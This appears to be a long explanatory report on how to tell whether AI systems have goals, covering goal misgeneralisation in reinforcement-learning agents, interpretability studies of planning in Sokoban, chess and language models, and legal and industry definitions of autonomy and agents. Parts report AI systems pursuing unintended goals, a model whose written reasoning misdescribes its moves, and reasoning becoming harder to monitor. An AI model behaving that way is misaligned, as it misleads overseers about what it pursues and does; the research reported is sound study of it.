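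Some training methods concentrate on levels with high regret, where the network falls furthest short of the best achievable result. In the corner maze, these methods led to the intended goal even when distinguishing levels made up only 1% of the training levels. They were more robust than standard training in most cases, but one of them did worse in the game with keys and chests because it estimated the best achievable result badly. These methods can't select distinguishing levels that never come up, unless they can create them by editing other levels.

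Some of the networks didn't clearly have either "the cheese" or "the corner" as their goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested networks in one maze with the cheese in 122 positions. With better training methods or more distinguishing levels, the networks reached the cheese in more of these positions. If a network reaches it in only half of them, a description of where it succeeds would predict its moves better than the name of either goal.

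Looking inside the network would not necessarily have settled the matter sooner. Langosco and colleagues examined one promising part, the critic in their actor-critic system, which estimates future reward. Its estimates were highest next to the wall at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference, which suggested that the agent's goal was to reach the wall. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, which fits "move right" better than "reach the wall".

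So the component that looked most like a stored goal gave the wrong prediction, probably because the critic helps train the actor but doesn't affect its moves after training. A mechanistic explanation has to identify the parts that control the behaviour, and the experimenter needs to intervene on the system to find them. Langosco and colleagues also point out that a system can competently pursue the wrong goal without searching over plans, so goal misgeneralisation isn't evidence of an inner search.

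### What more tests can settle

Langosco and colleagues mention a distinction from research on inferring goals from behaviour. Two goals that fit everything a system has done so far may still lead to different behaviour in some other situation, in which case more tests can show which one describes the system correctly. Or they may lead to the same behaviour in every situation, as when one is the other with all the rewards doubled, and then no further test can distinguish them.

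Most disagreements about real systems seem to be of this first kind. Moving the coin separates "collect the coin" from "run right", correcting the map separates the planner from the random mover, and devaluing the food separates a goal from a habit. But the evaluator has to think of the alternative before she can test for it. Langosco and colleagues had noticed that the wall was always there along with the coin, so they could test whether their agent was heading for the wall. In a more complicated environment, many features may always occur together, and the evaluator may not notice the one the system has learned to follow.

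The search program and its exact copy in a table are an example of the second kind of disagreement. They always make the same moves, so predicting those moves doesn't require knowing which is which. The difference matters mainly to an engineer who wants to change the goal, which is much easier in the program. Timing might also distinguish the two, since the program's search takes longer when the cheese is farther away. But the count for a 7 by 7 grid shows that such exact copies are impractical for all but the smallest tasks, so people who study large networks can mostly ignore them.

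Situations in which two systems would behave differently are harder to handle when nobody can test them beforehand. An evaluator can't safely give an AI system control of a real power station to see what it would do, and a simulation may leave out the feature that matters. Evidence about the mechanism could then improve her prediction, provided it concerns the parts that determine the system's behavior.

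## What has been found inside networks that act as if they had goals

Researchers have looked inside several trained networks for maps, plans and searches. Some of their evidence is only correlational, such as a probe that can predict a network's later moves from its inner activity. Causal evidence, where changing that activity changes how the network acts, is stronger because a network may contain information that it never uses. The theorems about world models also don't prove that a network uses the information it contains.

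### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible to finish. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that learned the game by trial and error on 8 by 8 grids with four boxes. The network is recurrent, so its activity carries over from one step to the next, and it processes each position three times before it moves. Nobody gave it a planning module or a model of how boxes move. Earlier research found that networks of this kind solve more levels if they have extra time at the start, which suggests planning but could have another cause.

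Bush and colleagues count a system as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and acts on the result. They looked for this as follows:

1. They trained probes to read two facts about each square: from which direction the player will next step onto it, and in which direction the player will next push a box off it. Probes that received the network's activity did far better than probes that received only the visible board, so the probes weren't simply working out the answers themselves.
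2. They watched the predicted paths develop. The paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time, like a two-way search. In some levels a path ran into an obstacle and a longer one replaced it. When the researchers held the player still for the first five steps, the predictions became more accurate.
3. They changed the activity in levels that have a short route and a long one. The network normally takes the short route. The researchers added the pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction where the long route began.

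When the researchers did this in the last of the network's three layers, the player walked the long way in 98.8% of trials and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. Random patterns of similar strength produced these results in 27.8% and 4.1% of trials. The effect on boxes was weaker in the first layer, at 56.2% compared with 31.5% for random patterns.

There is good causal evidence that the plans guide the network's moves. The evidence that the network evaluates alternatives is weaker, because it comes mainly from examples in which one path replaced another. Both findings could also have been peculiar to one network, so further work on the same design is valuable.

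### Information that predicts but does not control

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a separate network of this design and reached a similar conclusion at about the same time. The two studies share an author, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, so they are not fully independent. Their network has about 1.3 million parameters, and a probe could predict more than 90% of its box movements 50 steps ahead.

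Taufeeque and colleagues also tested whether changing what each probe read would change the network's actions. The table gives each probe's F1 score, which rewards finding true cases and penalises false alarms (100 is perfect), and the share of interventions that had the intended effect. For the last column, the researchers tried all three alternative directions or targets where they could, and counted a success if any worked.

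| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Average effect on actions | Best-case effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the player | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box predicted slightly better than the one for the player's direction, but changing what it read had even less effect. A successful probe is therefore poor evidence that a network uses the information in the form the probe reads. The information about which box comes next might have been a by-product of planning each box's path.

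A failed intervention also doesn't rule out that the network uses the information. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later studied the same network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* and, without using probes, found the player's direction in particular parts of its activity. Changing these parts had the intended effect 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the probe. The probes had relied partly on activity that merely accompanied the plan. The 53.2% may be an underestimate, because the player's direction matters only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the researchers included cases where the player was pushing one.

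The earlier study also found that the player often walks in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, although every step slightly reduces its reward. At the start of these circles, the box probe's predictions scored about 51, compared with 68 at similar moments elsewhere, and they improved faster during the circles than at other times. When the researchers made the player wait for six steps at the beginning, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that circling gives the network time to plan. If goal-directedness were measured only by how efficient the moves are, the circles would count as evidence against it, even though they help the network reach its goal.

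### How the network builds a plan

The 2025 study went beyond finding plans and worked out much of how the network makes them. The network stores its activity in 96 channels, each of which has one number for every square of the board. Taufeeque and colleagues found that 59 of these channels represent paths. A high number in a "box right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will go right. The network constructs a path in roughly this way:

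1. It detects boxes, targets and the player, and activates path channels on the squares next to them.
2. Learned connections extend each path one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. They favour straight lines over turns.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The same connections carry these back along the path and erase it, so that another path can form.
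4. If two paths disagree about the direction to take from a square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

The evidence for this account is largely causal. When the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5%. Removing the connections through which two directions compete left both paths active. After the researchers strengthened the connections that extend paths by a factor of 1.4, the network solved a 40 by 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, including the outer walls. The main features also appeared in four other networks trained from different random starting points. Still, the researchers could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels.

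Taufeeque and colleagues classified the same network differently in the two studies. In 2024 they reported, with low confidence, that it did not search by generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest value, because they had failed to find a value for each plan in its activity. In 2025 they found competing paths and a mechanism that chooses between them, and called the network a mesa-optimiser, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective.

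The search part of this claim seems right, at least if "search" includes paths that grow and compete within a network. The explicit objective is harder to identify, because the path channels appear to represent both what the network will do and how good that would be, with no obvious separate place where the objective is stored. The channels also don't represent the penalty for each step, which was part of the training reward. The network still usually takes short routes, because a short path from box to target connects sooner than a long one.

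Taufeeque and colleagues used this knowledge to make the network choose the longer of two routes. Someone who assumed that the network wants to finish in as few steps as possible would have predicted the wrong move there, even though that assumption fits most ordinary levels. Knowing the mechanism improved a prediction about an unusual situation here, as defenders of the mechanistic view had hoped.

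A different architecture can produce similar plans by a different process. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a ResNet, a network that keeps no memory between steps. A probe predicted its future box movements with an F1 score of 84.5, close to the recurrent network's 86.4. But the ResNet computes its plan within a single step and can't improve it by waiting, so a test that gave both networks extra time would tell them apart. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet, and in a recurrent network that plays a small version of Pac-Man.

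### Look-ahead in a chess network

Each part of the Sokoban network's activity corresponds to a square of the board, which makes the network easier to study. Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, contains a larger network with a similar advantage. It is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, but it treats each of the 64 squares as a language model treats a word or piece of a word. In play, the engine combines this network with a separate search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network alone. The network has 109 million adjustable numbers and, without search, chooses a move after processing the position once.

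To find positions in which a good move depends on later ones, the researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a smaller, weaker version of it did not. They then replaced the activity on one square at a time with activity from a slightly altered board. The square the player would move to after the opponent's reply was unusually important. Replacing its activity in one of the middle layers reduced the odds of the correct first move as much as a drop in probability from 50% to 13% would. Excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, the average reduction for the most sensitive other square was equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%.

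Jenner and colleagues also found a connection that often carries information from this later square back to the square of the first move. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, removing this connection alone had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. These interventions are causal evidence of look-ahead. The paper also reports a probe that predicts the player's later move with 92% accuracy, but that result is only correlational.

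The selection of puzzles limits how far the result generalises. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and they found weaker effects when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, but its look-ahead varies greatly with the position.

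The network can also look ahead correctly and then play a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, it would have chosen the correct move after an intermediate layer, but its final choice was wrong. The correct line of play ended in checkmate in 45.6% of these puzzles. Such failures are not rare, since nearly the same selection criteria gave 23,601 puzzles that the network solved.

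The look-ahead still worked in the failed puzzles, where interventions on the squares of future moves affected the probability of the correct move in much the same pattern as in solved puzzles. But the later layers increasingly favoured safe play, and 87.3% of the failed puzzles involved a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues changed the network's activity to counter this preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong.

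Leela meets a loose mechanistic definition of a planner, because it considers future moves and this affects its choice. But in thousands of these puzzles, it does not play the best move it has found. To predict its moves, we would need to know how strongly the look-ahead affects its choice relative to the network's other tendencies.

### A language model in a grid maze

Language models are harder to study this way because their internal activations aren't laid out in a grid that matches the maze. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, by Arghal and colleagues, is the closest counterpart to the Sokoban research. In that study, GPT-OSS-20B received the whole maze as text.

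The researchers compared 300 pairs of mazes to see whether the model depended on a particular layout. In each pair, they had reflected or rotated one maze, exchanged its rows and columns, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes significantly affected the model's performance, as we would expect if it was following the goal and not a habit such as "go right". It was less robust to irrelevant objects, such as a key with no door to open, which it sometimes fetched. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key, compared with 75.5% without it.

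The results also depended on showing the model the whole maze. When the researchers hid parts of it until the model came near, the model backtracked needlessly and walked towards known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a more capable model, made the same mistakes. The researchers left these mazes out of the main study because they couldn't tell whether the mistakes came from a lack of ability or a lack of goal-directedness.

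They then trained probes on activity from just before the model began its written reasoning and just after it finished. One set of probes was trained to reconstruct the maze. In 11 by 11 mazes, a linear probe, which can only add up weighted activity, identified 39.1% of the squares correctly, and a slightly more complex probe identified 75.7%. The more complex probe located the model and the goal to within two squares on average, even in the largest mazes, but was much worse at finding walls.

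This may mean that the model has only a rough map, or that it doesn't need to store a detailed one at the point where the researchers looked, since it can consult the maze in the prompt at any time. The gap between the two probes also makes the result harder to interpret. A simple probe may miss information that is there, while a flexible one may work out part of the answer itself. *Where's the Plan? (2026)* points out that a sufficiently flexible probe can even succeed by memorising the answers in its training data.

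Another set of probes tried to read the model's next ten moves all at once. The table compares the best of them with the map probe:

| What the probe had to get right | Before written reasoning | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Squares of the maze | 75% | 60% |
| The next move | 41.5% | 66.5% |
| All of the next five moves | 7.3% | Lower than before |

Random guessing would get the next move right 25% of the time and all of the next five moves right about 0.1% of the time. This baseline is easy to beat, since routes often continue in a straight line or in the general direction of the goal. To check whether the probe was solving the maze itself, the researchers tried larger probes, which did not do consistently better. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activity from the maze as a whole towards the immediate move. Longer plans may also still be available in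 the written reasoning, which these probes don't cover.

The evidence about both the map and the plan is so far correlational, because the attempt to get causal evidence mostly failed. The researchers ran the model on a maze in which the model or the goal was somewhere else, then copied the activity from that run into the original one. Copying it into one layer at a time did not change the model's move in any of 456 attempts. Copying it into all layers at once did, but copying everything the model has computed about the text of a different maze is close to showing it that maze, so this reveals little about which inner state controls the move. The map and the plan may be spread across many layers, as the researchers suggest, or the probes may have found information that the model doesn't use in that form.

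### Words chosen in advance

A much simpler task provides causal evidence of planning in language models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Before the model began the second line, words that could rhyme at the end of that line were already active inside it. When the researchers suppressed one of these words, the model wrote a line with a different ending. So the model considered possible rhymes before writing the line, rather than looking for one only when it reached the end. Taufeeque and colleagues note, however, that these explanations apply only to the particular prompts studied, whereas an analysis of a network's connections can apply to every input.

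Not every language model chooses words in advance. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale (2026)* tested this with grammar. The correct choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word, and the choice between "is" and "are" may depend on a number that the model hasn't written yet. Small models failed to plan ahead on these tasks even though they had the other skills required. For example, every model gave the correct number when the researchers supplied the correct verb. *Where's the Plan?* found that models can contain information suitable for planning without using it to plan. Only models of certain sizes and architectures formed sites where information about future text affected what they wrote.

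A probe's success can also depend on how predictable the text has become. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning (2026)*, researchers asked Llama and Qwen models to generate random samples and used the models' activity to predict later ones. The predictions were much worse for samples further ahead, but improved as the models generated more output. By the end, the predictions accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in Llama's future output and almost all of the variation in Qwen's. The models may have been settling on a plan, but text that follows an established pattern is easier to predict even without a plan inside the model. Only an intervention could distinguish between these explanations.

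### Plans written in plain English

Researchers can also read the reasoning that many language models write before they answer, but this reasoning can be wrong even when the answer is good, so it may not replace probes. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation? (2026)* studied a language model trained by trial and error to play noughts and crosses. In one position, the model chose the best available move and wrote that the move would force its opponent to block in the centre, after which the model could win. The centre was already occupied, and the model had also miscounted the pieces. In another position, it again chose the best move but wrote that only one square was empty, when there were five or more.

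The first position did not require a plan. Only two squares were empty, and the chosen move either won immediately or, if the model was playing the other side, was no worse than the alternative because both lost. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* concludes that the model was probably responding to features of the prompt rather than searching through possible games. If so, the written plan did not accurately describe whatever produced the move.

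Even where written reasoning is informative, it may not remain so. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the written reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become less monitorable, meaning that it was harder to tell from the text what the model was doing. An evaluator who relied on an earlier model's reasoning could therefore lose some of her evidence when the developer released a new model, even if her definition of a goal stayed the same.

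### Similar plans, different machinery

The table compares the main cases.

| Network | What researchers found | Kind of evidence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent Sokoban network | Paths that grow from both ends and compete | Causal | One game, with a layout that matches the board |
| Leela's chess network | Future moves that affect the current one | Causal | Later layers can override the result |
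| GPT-OSS-20B in mazes | A rough map and the next few moves | Mostly correlational | Changes to single layers had no effect |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku writing couplets | Rhyming words chosen before the line | Causal | Explanations apply to particular prompts |
| Language model playing noughts and crosses | Written plans that don't match the board | Evidence against inner search | A very small game |

In the first four cases, the network has information about later steps before it acts. Behaviour alone had not established this similarity between quite different architectures. But the networks look much less alike when their mechanisms are described in more detail. The Sokoban network extends paths over repeated rounds of processing and can use extra time to improve them. Leela has to fit its look-ahead into one pass through its layers. A language model can write down part of a plan and read it again,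 so some of its planning may happen in the text. A definition that requires "information about future actions that affects the present one" covers the cases with causal evidence, but only the Sokoban network would clearly meet a definition that requires paths to grow and compete.

There are also only a few of these cases, and researchers did not choose them at random. They picked the Sokoban network because its behaviour already suggested planning, and they selected chess positions where look-ahead was likely to help. We therefore can't infer how common such mechanisms are among trained networks. Both game-playing networks have activity that corresponds closely to squares on a board, which made their plans much easier to find. The methods that worked on them may not work on a large language model that runs a company's software.

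The experiments also provide more evidence about plans than about goals. Researchers made the Sokoban network take a different route to the same targets, but the probe for its next target had little effect on its actions. Nobody in these studies found a stored goal, replaced it, and showed that the network then used its existing skills to pursue the new one across many situations. That result would be much better evidence that the network contains a goal in Hubinger and colleagues' sense.

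## How functional definitions of autonomy have lasted in law, standards and industry

Researchers have found plans inside a few networks, but legislators, armies and standards bodies had to define autonomy without waiting for them to find goals. Most defined it by function, and three of their definitions are old enough to show what happens when the technology changes. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model law on electronic contracts for American states. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) is a directive on weapons, first issued in 2012. J3016, first published in 2014 by the engineering body SAE International, is a standard that sorts driving automation into six levels.

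| Definition | Operative words | Technology then | Technology now | Did the wording change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic agent (1999) | "without review or action by an individual" | Websites that take orders | Language models that negotiate | Not in the model law |
| Autonomous weapon system (2012) | "can select and engage targets without further intervention" | Homing missiles and automatic defences | Weapons and targeting tools that use trained networks | Slightly, in 2023 |
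| SAE levels (2014) | "dynamic driving task" | Cruise control, lane-keeping and experimental cars | Driverless taxis that rely on trained networks | Several revisions, but still six levels |

### Software that makes contracts

Under the 1999 Act, an electronic agent is a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records without human review. The drafters' examples are a bookshop's website that confirms an order, and a carmaker's computer that sends an order to a supplier's computer. If the supplier has an employee check each order, only the carmaker's side of the transaction is automated.

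The drafters assumed that such a program could act only within its preset programming. But they thought that, within the Act's useful life, programs might learn from experience, rewrite their own instructions and so act "autonomously, and not just automatically". Courts could then interpret the definition to fit, so the drafters did not have to predict the new architecture. In the Maine Legislature's *Maine Revised Statutes*, the definition still begins with the same words, and the notes on the definitions just before it record only their original enactment.

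The definition has lasted partly because the Act's purpose was to stop people from challenging a contract merely because it was electronic or because nobody had looked at it. How the program chose its response doesn't matter for that purpose. Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that the law has always treated intent in this practical way. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man claimed he was joking when he agreed to sell his farm, and the court held him to what his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed. For an electronic agent, they find the necessary intent in the decision to use it for transactions. On their account, a court can enforce the contract without deciding whether the program has goals.

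However, the definition covers both an order form and a language model that haggles. The form can accept only what its owner set it to accept, while the model might offer a discount that the owner never considered. The drafters described an electronic agent as acting "within the parameters of its programming", and it is unclear what those parameters would be for a model whose responses nobody wrote. It is harder to decide whether the discount binds the owner, and the Act leaves much of that question to other law. Gervais and Nay would apply the ordinary rules for human agents, such as whether the customer could reasonably rely on the agent's apparent authority. They expect courts to alternate between treating AI as a tool and as an independent actor, often without explaining why.

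### Weapons that select targets

The 2012 weapons directive, quoted in *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, used the words "human operator". The 2023 version has only "operator", but its glossary defines an operator as a person, so the change makes little difference. Human Rights Watch (2023) considers the definition preserved. According to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), advances in technology were one reason for the update, but the core of the directive stayed the same. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original, points out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that this was still the first major update to the policy since 2012.

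The directive distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which should engage only targets that an operator has selected. Homing missiles that find their target after launch can still count as semi-autonomous if their crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the selected targets will be in view when the missile starts searching. An operator can select a particular formation of tanks, but "any tank of this model" is too general to count as a selection. If a crew fires a missile at a formation they have selected, it is semi-autonomous, but the same missile would apparently be autonomous if they sent it to search for any tank of that model. An engineer could not tell the two cases apart by examining or testing the missile, because the difference is in what the crew decided.

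This makes the definition easy to apply to a new kind of seeker, but AI is now also used before anyone fires. The directive allows a semi-autonomous system to identify potential targets and show them to an operator, provided the operator keeps control over the selection. If software searches thousands of images and recommends one target, and an officer approves it after ten seconds, the weapon is as semi-autonomous as it would be if she had studied the images for a day. When the Department of Defense announced the update, it repeated that designs must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", but that phrase doesn't settle whether ten seconds is enough.

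The distinction may soon come under more pressure. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026. The doctrine envisages a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to ones in which AI initiates them and a person monitors it. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions and sees the lack of agreement about what "autonomous weapons" means as a gap. The 2023 wording may change soon, if it hasn't already, because a presidential memorandum of early June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel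 más amplio para la IA*.

### Driving levels that no test can confirm

The SAE levels describe how a person and a car divide the work of driving. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At level 3, the car does all the driving in certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when the car signals. A level 4 car doesn't need anyone to take over within its conditions, and a level 5 car can drive wherever a person could. These descriptions apply equally well to a car that follows hand-written rules and to one that uses a network to turn camera images into steering. SAE revised the standard in 2016, 2018 and 2021, mainly to clarify it and to add terms such as "remote assistance", but kept the six levels.

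An SAE level 2 car and a level 4 car may both drive across town for an hour without anyone touching the wheel. They differ in who is supposed to notice if the car fails to detect a cyclist. SAE therefore treats the level as a statement of the manufacturer's design intent, which, according to its standard, no set of tests could conclusively verify. The levels are functional, since they describe roles, but they are not behavioural. This is sensible for dividing responsibility between driver and manufacturer, but a safety inspector who knows only that a car is level 4 knows what its maker claims it can do and still has to find out how well it drives.

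### From a list of techniques to "infers"

The European Union has tried defining AI by technique as well as by function. In April 2021, the European Commission proposed an AI Act that defined an AI system as software that generated outputs, such as predictions or decisions, for objectives set by people and was developed with at least one technique listed in an annex. The annex listed machine learning, approaches based on logic and knowledge, and statistical approaches, including search and optimisation methods. The Commission could have amended the annex to add new techniques, but someone would have had to notice each one first.

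The final Act of 2024 has no such list. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy", may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". For the maze systems, the two versions compare as follows:

| System | 2021 proposal | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table copied from the search program | Arguably covered, because its engineer used a search method to fill it in | Probably not covered |
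| Search program | Covered | Unclear from the definition alone |
| Trained network | Covered | Covered |
| Language model with tools | Covered | Covered |

The new wording handles unfamiliar architectures better, because a system built with a technique unknown in 2021 can still infer. Critics usually call the wording vague. Almost any program works out an output from an input, so the definition's scope depends heavily on what "infers" means beyond that. "Varying levels of autonomy" barely narrows it, because a system needs only some independence from human involvement.

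In February 2025, the Commission published guidelines on the definition. They exclude basic data processing, some established optimisation methods, simple prediction systems and "classical heuristics". Their examples of classical heuristics include a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by a hand-written rule, without having learned from data. By that reasoning, the search program in the maze would probably fall outside the Act, although it is the one system that everyone agrees contains a search for a goal. The guidelines also warn against applying the definition mechanically and give no complete list of what it covers.

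Legislators removed the list of techniques from the definition, found that the functional wording did not clearly separate AI from ordinary software, and left the Commission to draw the line partly by how a system works. This is still an improvement on the annex, because the Commission can revise guidelines more easily than legislation, and until it does, the Act covers a new kind of system if it plausibly infers. But this flexibility leaves companies with some uncertainty about whether the Act applies to them.

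### A threshold that anyone can count

For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act also uses a measure tied to how developers build them. It presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the basic arithmetical steps of a computer. For many language models, a rough estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens in the training data)

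A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens comes to 9 × 10<sup>24</sup>, just under the threshold, while training it on 17 trillion tokens would bring it to 1.02 × 10<sup>25</sup>, just over.

A developer can make this estimate before training starts, whereas a test of behaviour needs a trained model. But the number of operations is only a proxy for capability, and the relation between the two changes with architecture and training method. Even the factor of six assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token, and some architectures use only a small share of them. A model that reasons at length before answering can also gain ability from computation after training, which the threshold doesn't count.

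The legislators anticipated some of this. The Commission can amend the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. It can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and developers of models above it can argue that theirs don't. Unlike the word "infers", the threshold is easy to measure now, but someone has to keep checking that it still picks out the models it was meant to.

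### What companies call an agent

In 1897, the judge Lord Herschell complained that no word was "more commonly and constantly abused than the word 'agent'". *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the remark, which was about human agents but applies at least as well to software. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) collects definitions of AI agents and finds that they differ starkly. Some product descriptions are too loose to settle whether a system that answers a single prompt would qualify as an agent.

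*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes definitions from two leading companies. OpenAI defines agents by the result, as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic defines them by what controls the steps, as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage".

Suppose two systems handle customers' complaints. In the first, the software always takes the same three steps. It calls a language model to summarise the complaint, calls the model again to draft a reply, and sends the reply. In the second, the model decides whether to look up the order, ask the customer a question or issue a refund. Both systems accomplish the task independently, so both are agents by OpenAI's definition. Only the second is an agent by Anthropic's, although a customer who received a good reply from each could not tell them apart.

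The difference would show if a complaint didn't fit the fixed program, for example because the customer had written to the wrong company. The first system would probably draft a reply anyway, and the second might find out what had happened. Anthropic's definition therefore supports a prediction that OpenAI's doesn't. But it also requires a particular architecture, the language model, so it excludes the search program, the lookup table and the trained network in the maze, as well as any future system that did the same work without a language model. OpenAI's definition would cover such a system, along with much ordinary software.

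### Bent's minimum requirements

Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, illustrates the confusion over the term with two papers from the same AI conference. One describes "agents" made by connecting several language models to make medical decisions, while the other describes agents trained by reinforcement learning to play games such as hide and seek. Bent argues that results about such different systems are hard to compare or reproduce, and that policymakers may adopt definitions that are already obsolete.

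Bent proposes three minimum requirements. An agent must have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment. It must pursue goals by planning and carrying out several steps. And it must keep and update some representation of the environment's state, which has to persist between interactions. A system that meets all three then gets a rating of threshold, intermediate or advanced on each of five dimensions:

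- environmental interaction, or how well it perceives and changes its surroundings
- goal-directed behaviour, from one narrow goal to abstract goals that it forms itself
- temporal coherence, or how well it keeps track of things over time
- learning and adaptation
- autonomy, or how well it operates and recovers from errors without outside guidance

A standard robot vacuum cleaner has threshold ratings for interaction and goals, but intermediate ratings for autonomy and temporal coherence because it stores a map and returns to its charger by itself. These ratings are more informative than arguing about whether it is "really" an agent.

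The minimum requirements are harder to defend. The search program in the maze works out its route again from each description and remembers nothing between moves, so it seems to fail the third requirement. A language model would pass if its scaffolding sent back the earlier moves, provided the scaffolding counts as part of the system. Bent also excludes static expert systems partly because they don't learn, but learning isn't one of the requirements, and the vacuum cleaner counts as an agent even though it can't improve through experience. For language models with tools, the test is whether their goal-directed behaviour goes "beyond simple pattern matching". This test concerns mechanism, and Bent gives no way to apply it from what the system does.

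Lassiter and Bent keep the five dimensions and collect ways to measure them. One measure for navigation is success weighted by path length:

SPL = (1/N) Σ S<sub>i</sub> × ℓ<sub>i</sub> / max(p<sub>i</sub>, ℓ<sub>i</sub>)

N is the number of attempts, S<sub>i</sub> is 1 for success and 0 for failure, ℓ<sub>i</sub> is the length of the shortest path, and p<sub>i</sub> is the length of the path the system took. Suppose the shortest path is 10 steps in each of four mazes. If a system takes 10 steps in two mazes, takes 20 in the third and fails in the fourth, its score is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) / 4 = 0.625. This measure works for any architecture, but it would penalise the Sokoban network's useful circling.

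Another measure divides a system's success rate under changed conditions by its ordinary success rate, capped at 1. If rearranging the tools' interfaces reduces success from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.75. A system that succeeds 5% of the time in both conditions scores 1, so the measure means little without the ordinary success rate. Lassiter and Bent also list "agent architecture" as a component of environmental interaction, and sort agents by whether they reason over an internal model or react by rules. This puts a mechanistic classification among the functional ones, even though an agent that reasons over a model and one that reacts by rules could get the same score for navigation.

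### A score for functional intentionality

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, want a score that regulators could use to decide how much oversight a system needs. Their Functional Intentionality Test uses only observable behaviour and applies to any architecture. Evaluators give a system between 0 and 4 points on each of five dimensions:

| Dimension | What the evaluator looks for | What earns 4 points |
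|---|---|---|
| Purpose (P) | A stable goal | Robust goals across contexts |
| Foresight (F) | Anticipation of consequences | Reliable forecasts of several possible futures |
| Volition (V) | Action that no prompt specified | Sustained self-direction across contexts |
| Temporal commitment (T) | Persistence through interruptions | Persistence under hostile or very noisy conditions |
| Coherence (C) | Steps and explanations that fit together | Consistent reasoning across contexts |

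The overall score is the plain average, (P + F + V + T + C) / 5. A system that scores below 1 is at level 0. Levels 1, 2 and 3 begin at scores of 1, 2 and 3, and level 4 begins at 3.6. In Chiappetta and Mahari's hypothetical example, a system that drafts contracts and revises them on its own initiative scores about 3.0, which is level 3. They would then require a lawyer to approve the key clauses.

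The average can hide a system's score for volition, the property that matters most for oversight. A system with 4 points on every dimension except volition, where it has none, scores 3.2. It never acts beyond its prompt, but it reaches the same level as a system with 3 points on every dimension, which launches multi-step plans by itself. The levels are also sensitive to small disagreements between evaluators. If one evaluator gave the contract system one point less for foresight, its score would fall from 3.0 to 2.8 and its level from 3 to 2. The volition scale can also give a system 2 points for asking for clarification but only 1 for filling small gaps without asking, although asking gives a person more control.

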